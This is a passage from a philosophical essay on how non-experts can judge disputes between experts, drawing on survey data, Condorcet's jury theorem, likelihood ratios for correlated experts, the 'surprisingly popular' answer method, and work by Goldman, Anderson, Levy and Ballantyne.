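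These are inclusive figures, which count a philosopher who endorses two theories under both. They are therefore not the shares of a field split three ways, and it is a coincidence that they add up to almost exactly 100%. The exclusive figures, which count only philosophers who endorse one theory and no other, are 20%, 21% and 25%. The remaining 34% come under "other", and nearly half of these endorsed more than one of the three theories.

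Some respondents counted as "other" have no theory for an outsider to adopt. In the PhilPapers survey, about 25% of philosophers chose neither answer to the trolley problem, which asks whether to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Of all respondents, 7.7% were undecided, 6.2% thought there was no fact of the matter and 5.1% found the question too unclear. Fewer than 4% held an alternative view or a combination.

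If exactly one of the three moral theories is true, and nobody under "other" holds it, at most 25% of the philosophers are right. Suppose an outsider sets her credences equal to the exclusive shares and reserves the remaining third for the possibility that all three theories are false. She then has a 15% chance of being right if she copies a random respondent and a 25% chance if she adopts virtue ethics. If she instead ignores "other" and rescales the remaining shares to 30%, 32% and 38%, her chances are 34% if she copies one of the remaining philosophers at random and 38% if she adopts virtue ethics. Copying at random is then barely better than guessing blindly among the three theories, which gives her a 33% chance.

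In 2009 virtue ethics had 18% support, so it might seem to have doubled its following in eleven years and gone from last place to first. But the 2020 survey covered many more departments and made it easier to endorse several answers. For a fair comparison, PhilPapers uses only exclusive answers, from the original 99 departments and 100 similar ones in 2020:

| Theory | 2009, leading departments | 2020, similar departments | 2020, all departments |
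|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| Other | 32.3% | 38.0% | 33.8% |

Virtue ethics did not become more popular in the leading departments, where deontology came first in both years. An outsider who followed the most popular theory in 2020 would therefore have become a deontologist or a virtue ethicist depending on which philosophers she counted. Which philosophers she counts matters even more for the question of whether God exists. Among philosophers who took a side, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured theism, compared with 17% of everyone else.

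### How people come to hold a theory

Brennan's agnostic studies philosophy herself rather than copying a random philosopher. Her chance of being right is Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is the probability that her studies lead her to theory *i*. The proportionality assumption requires each *q*ᵢ to equal *s*ᵢ, and Brennan admits that for real people it probably does not. He says that a Christian who takes up philosophy is more likely than an atheist to become a natural law theorist, and that a graduate student in ethics is more likely to become a Kantian at Harvard than at the Australian National University. Bourget and Chalmers also found that philosophers' views correlate with their age, gender and nationality.

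Suppose again that A, B and C have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At one university, 80% of students come to accept B, and the rest divide equally between A and C. A student there has a 31% chance of being right. At a university where 80% come to accept A, her chance would be 45%. If she does not know where she will study, she can treat herself as a typical student. Her chance is then sensibly estimated at 38%, as long as new students will divide as today's philosophers do. The correlation with age gives her some reason to doubt that they will.

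Brennan sets these influences aside by supposing that his agnostic has no leanings and meets every doctrine equally often. But then it is unclear why she would adopt one doctrine rather than another. He allows that she might remain agnostic. She might also do better than most philosophers, because she has no earlier commitments to defend. For example, 40% of a field's members might start without commitments and be right 70% of the time, while the other 60% mostly defend what they already believed and are right 10% of the time. The field's average accuracy would be 34%, but the agnostic, who also starts without commitments, could expect 70%.

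An outsider without convictions could equally do worse than average, if such people tend to accept whatever the most persuasive teacher tells them. Which is more likely depends on how people form beliefs. Brennan also notes that even if having no convictions helped, outsiders who already lean towards a view would still have reason to distrust philosophy, since it might only help them rationalise that view.

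Outsiders who defer to an expert also seldom pick one at random. They are more likely to trust someone they have seen on television or who teaches nearby. Viewers of *Anne Will* saw one professor on each side, so a viewer who chose between them by tossing a coin had only an even chance of siding with Wichmann, although the overwhelming majority of researchers agreed with him.

### Missing, divided and compatible theories

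The examples so far have mostly assumed that some expert already holds the true theory, but Brennan's agnostic worries that none of the existing theories is true. If the probability of this is *u*, the probabilities of the existing theories add up to 1 − *u*, and no way of choosing among their supporters can be right more often than that. Suppose that *u* is 0.4 and that A, B and C share the remaining 0.6 in proportion to their support. A random expert's chance of being right falls from 38% to 23%, and the probability that theory A is true falls from 50% to 30%. If *u* is more than a half, even an outsider who always picked the expert most likely to be right would usually end up with a false theory.

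The chances also depend on how finely one divides the theories. Consequentialists, for example, disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing good in itself. If A, B and C each come in two equally popular and equally probable versions, at most one of which is true, a random expert has a 19% chance of holding the true version, and the best single choice has a 25% chance of being true. In the 2020 survey, 52% of philosophers favoured only physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, when the alternative was non-physicalism. When they chose among five theories of consciousness, functionalism was the most popular, with 30%.

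Dividing only one theory into versions can even change which theory is most popular. If A's supporters split equally between two versions, each version has 25% and B comes first with 30%, though nobody has moved from A to B. An outsider can avoid this by asking which broad family of theories is right before asking which member is. Chalmers suggests something similar for measuring convergence in science. If a question offers a few broad options that cover every possibility, he argues, scientists can agree on the right kind of theory even when their detailed theories are false. But a broad answer may tell the outsider less than she wanted to know.

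Some theories can be true together. If A and B are compatible and both true, 80% of the experts in the example hold a true theory, which is above the 50% ceiling. Many of them might still be partly wrong, because an expert who accepts A and thinks it rules out B is mistaken about B. If the full answer is A and B combined, only experts who accept both have it. In normative ethics, where about 15% of philosophers endorsed more than one theory, an outsider would need to find out whether the camps contradict one another before comparing their sizes.

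### Whether credence should match popularity

In *Scepticism About Philosophy*, the agnostic says she must regard the competing theories as about equally likely to be true, or perhaps likely in proportion to how many good philosophers accept them. Neither follows from the proportionality assumption, which is about which theory she will come to accept. If 30% of the people in a town believe the local lottery is rigged, a newcomer may well have a 30% chance of coming to believe it too, but that doesn't make it 30% likely that the lottery is rigged.

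Matching credences to shares has an advantage over treating all theories as equally probable. An outsider might give A, B and C a third each and then learn that A comes in two versions. If she now gives each of the four theories a quarter, her credence in A rises to a half merely because she has described it in more detail. Matching credences to shares avoids this problem because the supporters of the two versions add up to the supporters of A.

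However, someone who matched her credences strictly to expert shares would give no credence to a theory that nobody holds. Before anyone had thought of the theories that experts now accept, she would have ruled them all out.

The policy would be well calibrated only if theories with 30% support turned out to be true about 30% of the time. Checking this requires questions that experts once disagreed about and have since settled. Mathematics has such questions. Chalmers counted in 2015 that mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900, and had partly solved seven more. He found that philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, and had come close on almost none. So a historian might be able to find out how often the more popular answer to a mathematical problem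 proved correct, but nobody can yet do the same for theories of right action.

Without such a check, the outsider has to consider why a theory is popular. If philosophers accept it mainly because of where they studied, its popularity is poor evidence for it. But if experts judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is somewhat more likely than not to be right, the jury theorem implies that an answer with 60% support can be much more than 60% likely to be right.

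## When the number of experts on a side is evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be far more reliable than its individual members. His jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers. If each voter has the same chance of picking the right answer, that chance is above 50%, and the voters judge independently, then the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

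List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated how fast the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11, 93% in a group of 51 and 98% in a group of 101. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right only 74% of the time.

Voters in the theorem behave like tosses of a biased coin. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time may well show more tails than heads in ten tosses, but it almost never does in a thousand. By the same reasoning, if each voter does worse than chance, say by being right 40% of the time, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

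### Three or more theories

When several theories compete, experts may well be right less than half the time. List and Goodin proved that the leading theory can still be a good guide, as long as each expert is more likely to choose the true theory than any particular false one. The true theory is then likelier than any other to have the most supporters, and its chance of having the most approaches 100% as the number of experts grows.

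For example, suppose each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the true option and a 30% chance of choosing each of two false ones. In a group of 51, the true option gets more votes than either false one 67% of the time. Brennan's agnostic wanted a better than even chance of being right, and she could get one here even though each expert is usually wrong. But she needs a large group if the experts are barely better than guessers. With chances of 34%, 33% and 33%, the true option comes first only 49% of the time, even among 1,001 voters.

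These figures measure how often the leading theory would be true over many votes. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, distinguishes this frequency from the probability that a theory is true given one particular vote, which is what an outsider wants to know once she has seen how the experts divide.

Suppose that 100 experts choose independently among theories A, B and C, exactly one of which is true, again with a 40% chance of choosing the true theory and a 30% chance of choosing each false one. Forty choose A, thirty choose B and thirty choose C. If A is true, forty experts were right and sixty were wrong, and the probability of their choices is 0.4⁴⁰ × 0.3⁶⁰. If B is true, thirty were right and seventy were wrong, and the probability is 0.4³⁰ × 0.3⁷⁰. Dividing one by the other gives

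(0.4/0.3)¹⁰ = (4/3)¹⁰ ≈ 18.

The vote therefore favours A over each of its rivals, B and C, by about 18 to 1. If the outsider thought the three theories equally probable beforehand, she should now give A a probability of about 18/(18 + 1 + 1), or 90%, although only 40% of the experts accept it. If she had started with 10% for A and 45% for each rival, she should now give A about 66%.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many votes A leads by, so the same percentage split can support very different conclusions. If ten experts split 4–3–3, A leads by one vote and is only 40% likely to be correct. In a similar example from Kelly with two options, 50 people who are each right 60% of the time split 30–20, and the majority is more than 98% likely to be right. A unanimous vote of ten such people would be equally good evidence.

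### Whether the experts do better than chance

All these calculations assume that the outsider knows how reliable the experts are, which she can't learn from the vote alone. Goodin points out that if a large electorate splits 60–40, its members are on average right either 60% or 40% of the time, and we can't tell from the count which. Likewise, experts might split 40–30–30 among theories A, B and C because A is true and 40% of them recognised it, or because B is true and 40% of them made the same mistake and chose A.

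Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, argues that on many questions nobody has good reason to think philosophers are right more than half the time. She bases this on research into myside bias, people's tendency to evaluate evidence in a way that favours what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, psychologists showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one suggesting it deters murder and one suggesting it does not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. Smith adds that more intelligent people are just as prone to this bias, and concludes that agreement among philosophers gives no reason to accept what they agree on.

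Bias alone does not establish this conclusion. If philosophers begin with varied opinions and defend them stubbornly, their bias makes them less reliable and closer to guessers, but a large enough count could still reveal a slight tendency towards the truth. The problem is worse if most philosophers begin with the same false belief and interpret the arguments in its favour, because adding more of them to the count will make the false answer look more certain.

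### Experts who make the same mistakes

Experts who read the same books and learn from the same teachers tend to make the same mistakes. Here, the correlation ρ measures how closely two experts' answers go together once the truth is fixed, so it leaves out agreement that arises only because both are good at finding the truth. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same answer.

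A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much correlation weakens a vote. If every pair among *n* experts has correlation ρ, their average opinion varies about as much as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 100/10.9, or about 9. Shrinking the vote in the same proportion reduces A's lead over each rival from ten votes to about 0.9, and its advantage from 18 to 1 to (4/3)⁰·⁹, or about 1.3 to 1. The probability of A falls from 90% to about 39%.

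| Correlation between experts | Number of independent experts they are worth | A's lead after shrinking | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 17 | 1.7 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 39% |

A's probability of 39% is close to its 40% share of the vote only by coincidence, so the match is no reason to treat vote shares as probabilities. Adjusting for correlation shrinks A's lead to about one vote, and one vote from an expert who is right 40% of the time makes a theory 40% probable. If the experts had been right half the time and chosen each false theory a quarter of the time, the same vote with the same correlation would have made A about 49% probable.

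Adding experts hardly helps once their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, a million experts provide no more evidence than ten independent ones. Smith cites a related result by the philosopher David Estlund, who showed that when some voters partly follow opinion leaders, the effect is like having a smaller group.

The formula is an approximation, because it treats every pair of experts as equally correlated. Suppose the forty supporters of A all copy one teacher, while the other sixty experts judge independently. The forty then count as one vote, against thirty for B and thirty for C, and A becomes the least probable theory by far. The outsider needs to know which experts depend on which others, and she can't learn that from an average correlation.

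Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is in their own field. According to Jaksland, neither the optimists, such as Kelly and Grundmann, nor their critics have estimated how much dependence would matter. He calculates a lower limit on the majority's reliability and finds that if dependence is moderate and the members are fairly reliable, the majority is more reliable than the average member, even with the worst possible pattern of dependence. Jaksland accepts that nobody knows whether philosophers meet these conditions.

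### Goldman's argument about followers

Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. If the guru is right 80% of the time, so is each disciple, but an outsider who has heard the guru learns nothing more by polling the disciples. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four got it from the same source.

Goldman makes the point precise with likelihood ratios. Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim H. The outsider should compare how probable X's belief would be if H were true with how probable it would be if H were false:

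P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If X would believe H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, the ratio is 4. An outsider who began with even odds should now think H 80% probable. When she learns that a second expert, Y, also believes H, she multiplies the first ratio by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

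A disciple agrees with the guru whether he is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and the outsider multiplies the odds of H by 1. Y's agreement also adds nothing if she follows X 40% of the time whether he is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. But if Y agrees with X 90% of the time when he is right and only 30% of the time when he is wrong, the outsider multiplies the odds by 3, and the probability of H rises from 80% to 92%.

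Y can be useful in this way even if she learnt about H from X. Goldman describes a colleague who listens to X's reasons, thinks of objections X never considered, and accepts H only after answering them. She would have had a chance of catching X's mistake, and she could also have run her own experiment. Experts therefore don't need to work in isolation for their agreement to count, and scientists who criticise one another's work may give an outsider good reason to take their numbers seriously.

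The philosopher John Pollock suggested that an outsider may treat experts as independent until she learns otherwise. Goldman rejects this because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third expert. He accepts that numbers may settle the matter when nearly all the other experts take one side. When the split is closer, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. He would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders.

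### Followers who choose their leaders well

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) argues, with qualifications, that non-experts can go by the number of experts on each side. He rejects Goldman's principle that an opinion adds no evidence if it depends completely on someone else's. Alves and Posselt explain his objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with the example of people who repeat a weather forecaster's predictions. These people may be bad at forecasting the weather but good at judging forecasters. If they repeat her predictions because they know her record, their agreement is evidence that she is worth listening to.

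A person's agreement with an expert can be evidence even if that person knows nothing about the subject, provided they can tell good experts from bad ones. Suppose an outsider thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or a fraud, and right half the time. If rain and no rain are otherwise equally likely, a forecast of rain makes rain 70% probable. The outsider then learns that a neighbour also expects rain because of the forecast. The neighbour knows nothing about the weather but can always tell good forecasters from frauds and follows only good ones, so rain is now 90% probable.

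This case fits Goldman's formula better than it first seems to. The neighbour follows only good forecasters, who are right more often than frauds, so the outsider should expect him to agree with a forecast more often when it is true. But his agreement supports the forecast only by indicating that the forecaster is good. If the outsider already knew that she was, agreement from the neighbour, or from a thousand others like him, would add nothing.

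Coady also discusses what economists call information cascades. Suppose diners choose between two restaurants one after another, each with a private hint about which is better. If the first two choose the same restaurant, the third may reasonably follow them even if her own hint favors the other. Those behind her can reasonably do the same, so a long queue may provide no more evidence than the first two diners' hints.

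Jennifer Lackey argues more generally that we don't need a principle about independence to explain why some opinions add no support. She distinguishes between merely parroting another person and relying on them autonomously, which involves checking their reliability and comparing their claims with one's own background knowledge. Autonomous agreement adds support even if the belief rests entirely on the other person's word. Lackey attributes the parrot's failure to add support to his irrationality, not his dependence, since someone who would believe anything he heard is not an epistemic peer of the experts he repeats.

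In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Dawn knows how to tell a chicken's sex from its head movements. Millions of other people know a different method, based on the chicken's strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a chicken to be female, and everyone else judges it to be male. An outsider who knows all this should think the two answers about equally likely, because exactly one of two equally good methods has failed. The millions of people using the strut method provide no more evidence than one person using it would, even if each of them discovered it alone.

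Barnett concludes that how much agreement counts as evidence depends on whether an outsider could have predicted it. If she could have been certain that two people would give the same answer, the second answer adds nothing. This fits much of what Lackey says about autonomous followers. If a student copies a classmate only after deciding that the classmate is reliable, his copying gives the outsider evidence, provided she did not know how he would decide. If she already knew that he trusted the classmate, she has already used that evidence, and his copied answer adds nothing.

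In Barnett's main calculation, two students are each right five times in six, so one student's answer to a yes-or-no question has an 83% chance of being right. If the second student always copies the first, the chance stays at 83%. If they work independently and agree, it rises to 96%, because they are both right 25 times in 36 and both wrong only once. It can rise even higher if they are not independent, because two students who never make a mistake on the same question are always right when they agree. For a similar reason, agreement between rival schools may be especially valuable to an outsider if the schools tend to make mistakes on different questions.

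Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, also denies that independence alone makes a group more trustworthy. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén had offered a proof that a consensus is more likely to be true when the experts are more independent. Experts who depend on one another reach a consensus more often, but Dellsén assumed that they do not do so more often when the claim is true, so all their extra agreement must be on false claims. If one assumes instead that both groups agree equally often on false claims, the proof implies that a consensus among the less independent experts is more likely to be true. For instance, two experts who explain their reasoning to each other might rule out mistakes that neither could have ruled out alone.

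Wright thinks experts are most useful when they bring different skills and knowledge to a problem. Ten experts with the same skills and knowledge, even if each thought independently, would be like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Requiring experts to differ in this way is stricter than requiring that they not copy one another, and the philosopher Neil Levy doubts that outsiders can assess even whether experts are independent.

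### Who enters a field

Experts also choose what to specialise in, and this can distort a count even if none of them influences another. The PhilPapers figures for theism are 78% among specialists in philosophy of religion and 17% among other philosophers. People who already believe in God have more reason to spend a career on arguments about God, so the gap need not mean that the people who know the arguments best find them convincing.

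The survey figures fit two extreme explanations. In the first, 17% of young philosophers are theists, nobody ever changes their mind, and theists are about 17 times as likely as atheists to choose philosophy of religion. This would make 78% of its specialists theists. In the second, the starting share is the same, but theists and atheists are equally likely to choose the field, and no theist loses faith. To reach the same 78%, studying the arguments would have to convert nearly three-quarters of the atheists who entered.

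If selection explains the whole difference, specialists would be mostly theists whether or not God exists, so the theist majority is not evidence either way. Similarly, most astrologers believe in astrology because people who think it is nonsense seldom take it up. The outsider would learn more from what specialists believed before they specialised and how many changed their minds in each direction. She would also have to count those who left the field, since philosophers who stop believing in God may also lose interest in the subject.

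Counting only philosophers outside the speciality does not solve the problem. They may not know the best arguments, and their numbers may also reflect selection, for example if religious students tend to study theology instead of philosophy. Counting all philosophers combines these effects without removing them.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, devised a way to find a correct answer that only a minority gives. They ask each person what the answer is and what share of other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

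One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city. They expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they realise that many others will get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a high share of yes votes, and "no" gets more votes than people expected.

To see why this works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but 60% say yes when it is not. The majority says yes in either case. Suppose also that everyone knows these two figures, though many are unsure which case they are in. Someone certain that Philadelphia is not the capital predicts 60%, and someone unsure predicts a figure between 60% and 90%. The average prediction might be 75%. The actual figure is 60%, so "no" is surprisingly popular. If Philadelphia were the capital, the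 actual figure would be 90%, and "yes" would be more popular than predicted.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on US state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and art prices. Overall it made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. Confidence helps little on a question like the one about Philadelphia, because people with the wrong answer can be as sure as people with the right one.

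An outsider can use this method to find a true theory that most experts reject only if the experts would have voted differently had the answer been different, and if they have some idea how their votes would have changed. It is hard to say what share of philosophers would accept physicalism if it were false. If they accept it because of their training and temperament, the share might be the same, in which case neither their votes nor their predictions would help show whether it is true.

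A theory can also be surprisingly popular because experts misjudge their colleagues. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to predict the results of the 2009 survey, their predictions were quite inaccurate. Suppose that 17% of a group of philosophers are theists. The theists estimate this share correctly, but the atheists, who seldom meet theists, estimate 10%. The average prediction is about 11%, so theism is surprisingly popular. If the atheists had guessed 25%, atheism would be surprisingly popular. The atheists' guesses have nothing to do with whether God exists in either case.

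If a survey has been published and philosophers simply repeat its results as their predictions, no answer will be more popular than expected. The researchers could check their method against a list of capitals or auction prices, but there is no agreed list of true philosophical theories to check it against.

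## Judging experts by their arguments, credentials and interests

If counting experts does not settle a dispute, an outsider can try to find out which of them deserve more trust. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that she could use without becoming an expert herself:

- the arguments that the rivals give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the rivals by people who can judge expertise, including the degrees and posts that these people award;
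- the rivals' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Agreement among experts is weak evidence unless their errors are at least partly independent, and an expert's track record helps only if it includes claims that a non-expert can now check. Arguments, credentials and interests are easier to check, and in most fields she can learn something about them from a few online searches.

### Following an argument and watching one

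An outsider who hears both sides might work out for herself who is right. Goldman says that she has direct argumentative justification for a conclusion if she is justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support it. She seldom gets this from experts' arguments, because she cannot check many of their technical premises and does not understand some of them. For instance, a viewer of *Anne Will* would have needed to know whether breathing a lot of gas for a few minutes harms people in the same way as breathing a little all day to assess Köhler's point about smokers.

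The outsider might instead judge the experts by how they argue, which can give her what Goldman calls indirect argumentative justification. In a debate, one expert might rebut all the evidence his opponent brings up, while his opponent rebuts none of his. The outsider can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that the first expert knows more, which would make him more likely to be right.

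Goldman also mentions speed and fluency, which may show that an expert has already thought through the objections. He considers them much weaker signs, because practised debaters and coached witnesses have them too. Judged by speed and fluency, Köhler did better on *Anne Will*, though he had never done research on the subject. Grundmann doubts that performance in argument deserves substantial weight, because a quack can raise as many objections as a real expert and answer just as fast. The outsider would have to be an expert herself to count only the good objections and correct answers.

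Even an outsider who judges performance well may gain little, because she has to infer expertise from performance and then truth from expertise. Suppose that exactly one of two experts is right about the disputed question. Let *a* be the probability that she picks out the better expert and *b* the probability that the better expert is right. If performance bears on the question only by revealing expertise, her chance of siding with the truth is

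*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

| Chance that she picks the better expert | Better expert right 50% of the time | Better expert right 60% of the time | Better expert right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 54% | 66% |
| 90% | 50% | 58% | 82% |
| 100% | 50% | 60% | 90% |

When a specialist debates a charlatan, a non-expert benefits greatly from being able to tell them apart. But if two experts are equally likely to be right, she can do no better than tossing a coin, however good she is at judging debates.

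Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes a more modest test. She imagines someone who denies evolution and says that there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist answers by naming a series of fossils that lead from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The denier repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still notice that he has not responded, a failure Anderson calls dialogic irrationality. If he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but the listener could not have faulted him for failing to respond.

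This test can therefore expose a bad expert but does little to identify a good one. It is also unlikely to distinguish between the two sides in a long dispute among competent people. Philosophers who disagree about free will, for example, have been replying to one another's objections for generations.

### Degrees, posts and prizes

Outsiders can check an expert's credentials, which Goldman treats as a form of agreement. When a university awards a doctorate, its examiners certify that the graduate has mastered the methods they consider essential and accepts what they take to be the basic facts. An outsider can infer from this that the graduate is competent only if the examiners were competent too. An examination set by astrologers, for example, could show that a candidate knows astrology, but not that astrology is true.

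Anderson describes how an ordinary citizen could use credentials, assuming that she has a high-school education and can search the web. Anderson ranks people's testimony on a scientific question roughly as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. laypeople;
2. people with a science degree;
3. scientists with a doctorate in another field;
4. scientists from another field with a relevant skill, such as statistics;
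5. scientists with a doctorate in the field;
6. active researchers in the field;
7. researchers whose findings their colleagues build on;
8. leaders of the field, such as winners of its major prizes.

The weight of testimony increases most steeply over the last three ranks. This ranking would have helped viewers of *Anne Will* because it places Köhler below the active researchers who disagreed with him.

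However, people at the top of the ranking can be badly wrong. *Misplaced trust in expertise* lists Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine, and Robert Malone, who did pioneering research on mRNA vaccines, among the apparent experts who promoted false beliefs about Covid-19 vaccines. It uses the term "rogue expert" for someone who has the necessary competence but systematically gives unreliable advice on some subject. Grundmann adds that awards reflect past achievements, and that some papers attract citations because they are controversial. Even a peer-reviewed paper may be false, since reviewers accept work they find important and well argued without necessarily agreeing with it.

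An outsider can often recognise a rogue expert because nearly all his colleagues disagree with him, but she can't do this when the field is divided. Consequentialists and deontologists both hold chairs at leading universities, so she can't use their credentials to decide which theory to accept.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the trustworthy experts reach a consensus, and then to accept it even if a handful of scientists dissent. Her criteria are meant to help citizens recognise such a consensus, for example on climate change, and don't help anyone choose a side before one exists.

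### Money, careers and honesty

If two people contradict each other and only one of them has a reason to lie, it makes sense to trust the other. Goldman accepts this common-sense rule and adds that interests can also distort a sincere expert's judgement. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies.

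A gap this large can make a favourable report almost worthless as evidence. Suppose that 38% of new drugs deserve an unfavourable report, that non-profit studies identify all of them, and that company studies identify only some of them, so that 5% of company reports are unfavourable. Out of 100 company reports, 95 will not be unfavourable, and 33 of those will be about drugs that deserved worse. An outsider who reads one of the 95 should therefore think there is a 35% chance that the drug is bad, only slightly below the 38% she started with. An unfavourable report from a company would be much stronger evidence, because the company had a reason not to reach that conclusion.

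Companies may mainly pay for studies of drugs that they already expect to do well. Reports of those studies would then be more favourable than reports of other studies even if every researcher were impartial, so the gap between them does not prove that money distorted the reports.

Anderson looks for other signs of dishonesty, including earlier fraud, selective use of data and repeated misrepresentation of opponents. But outsiders can misread these signs. When private emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia became public, many readers took them as evidence of misconduct, although the scientists were following normal practice (Watson 2025, *Expert Authority and Objectivity*).

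Goldman thinks a bias shared by an entire field is more serious than one expert's conflict of interest, because an outsider cannot detect it by comparing the field's members. For instance, researchers in a field that competes with others for funding might all exaggerate the strength of their evidence. Philosophers on every side want to publish, find jobs and see their own theories succeed. These interests may well make them less reliable, but they give an outsider little reason to prefer one theory to another.

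### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's criteria distinguish good experts from bad ones when applied correctly. But he argues that an outsider who really does not know whom to trust cannot apply them correctly, because she would need the expertise she lacks.

Levy argues that an outsider needs background knowledge to apply the criteria for judging experts. To judge a debate by more than the speakers' rhetorical skill, she has to understand the issues. Before she relies on a majority, she has to know whether its members defer to one another too much, and the right amount of deference differs from field to field. A biologist, for example, can reasonably take the theory of evolution partly on trust. The outsider also has to judge how much different interests distort research. Climate sceptics accept money from industry,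 but many climate scientists depend on grants for their salaries, and sceptics say that this corrupts them. Levy does not believe that the two are comparable, but he thinks it takes knowledge of how science works to see why.

Levy also argues that skilled advocates can imitate the signs of expertise. Opponents of climate science have recruited distinguished scientists, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and have set up their own institutions and prizes. The effect of such imitation can be measured with the likelihood ratios that Goldman uses for agreement among experts. Suppose 90% of reliable experts display a sign of reliability, such as a convincing answer to every objection, but only 30% of unreliable ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 3 to 1, so an outsider who began with even odds should think an expert who displays the sign is 75%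 likely to be reliable. If 85% of unreliable experts learn to display it, that probability falls to 51%.

This explains why the criteria might fail when one side dishonestly prolongs a dispute. In an honest dispute, both sides have real expertise and so display the same signs without imitation. Levy adds that to choose between them, an outsider would have to settle a question that the experts themselves find too hard.

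He also remarks that a dispute tends not to last when everyone can easily read the experts' track records. The same is probably true of credentials and interests. If all the defenders of one theory of consciousness were amateurs paid by a company, philosophers would have stopped discussing it long ago. These signs are therefore likely to be least useful in the disputes that persist.

According to Levy, people use the criteria in everyday life only to extend trust they already have. A viewer of Fox News and a reader of the *New York Times* both tend to believe an expert whom their preferred outlet introduces with a title and an institution. Both extend their trust in the outlet to the expert, which is a sensible response to the evidence they have. If either ends up with false beliefs, it is usually because the outlet was unreliable, not because they forgot to check credentials. The criteria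 give little help to people who have no trust to extend or whose trust is already misplaced. Levy therefore thinks that changing people's surroundings, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach, would be more useful than giving outsiders better checklists.

### Whether choosing an expert is trespassing

Levy compares the outsider to experts who make pronouncements about other people's subjects. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls such experts epistemic trespassers. They have the evidence and skills to judge well in one field, but they pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence, the skills or both. Ballantyne gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

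Trespassing is hard to avoid when a question belongs to several fields. To explain the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne argues that an expert who knows that she lacks some of the relevant evidence or skills has a reason to be less confident in her answer, unless she has good grounds for believing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that her own evidence is conclusive, or that her skills transfer to the other field. He thinks that trespassers rarely have good grounds for any of these beliefs.

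Skills do sometimes transfer. In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Boys who had learnt how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. But transfer between academic fields is much less dependable, and people who fail at it often believe they have succeeded. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley add that even a trespasser with the right skills and evidence needs a good sense of whom to defer to and how.

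Levy argues that an outsider who chooses between experts is doing the same thing as a "trespasser", an expert who makes judgments outside their own field, but with even less to rely on. If a brilliant chemist is unreliable about medicine, someone with no expertise at all is unlikely to do better.

Calling an outsider a trespasser does not strengthen Levy's objection. Ballantyne sets laypeople aside in his discussion, and he objects to confident opinions about another field, not to investigating it. He also describes a mechanic who can check an engine for a fault with either a fairly reliable five-minute test or one that takes hours. If the quick test finds no fault, she can reasonably believe its result without running the other. An outsider with a fairly reliable sign of expertise could likewise trust it without understanding the science behind the experts' claims. Levy's objection therefore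 depends on his argument that the outsider has no such sign.

### Whether judging is easier than discovering

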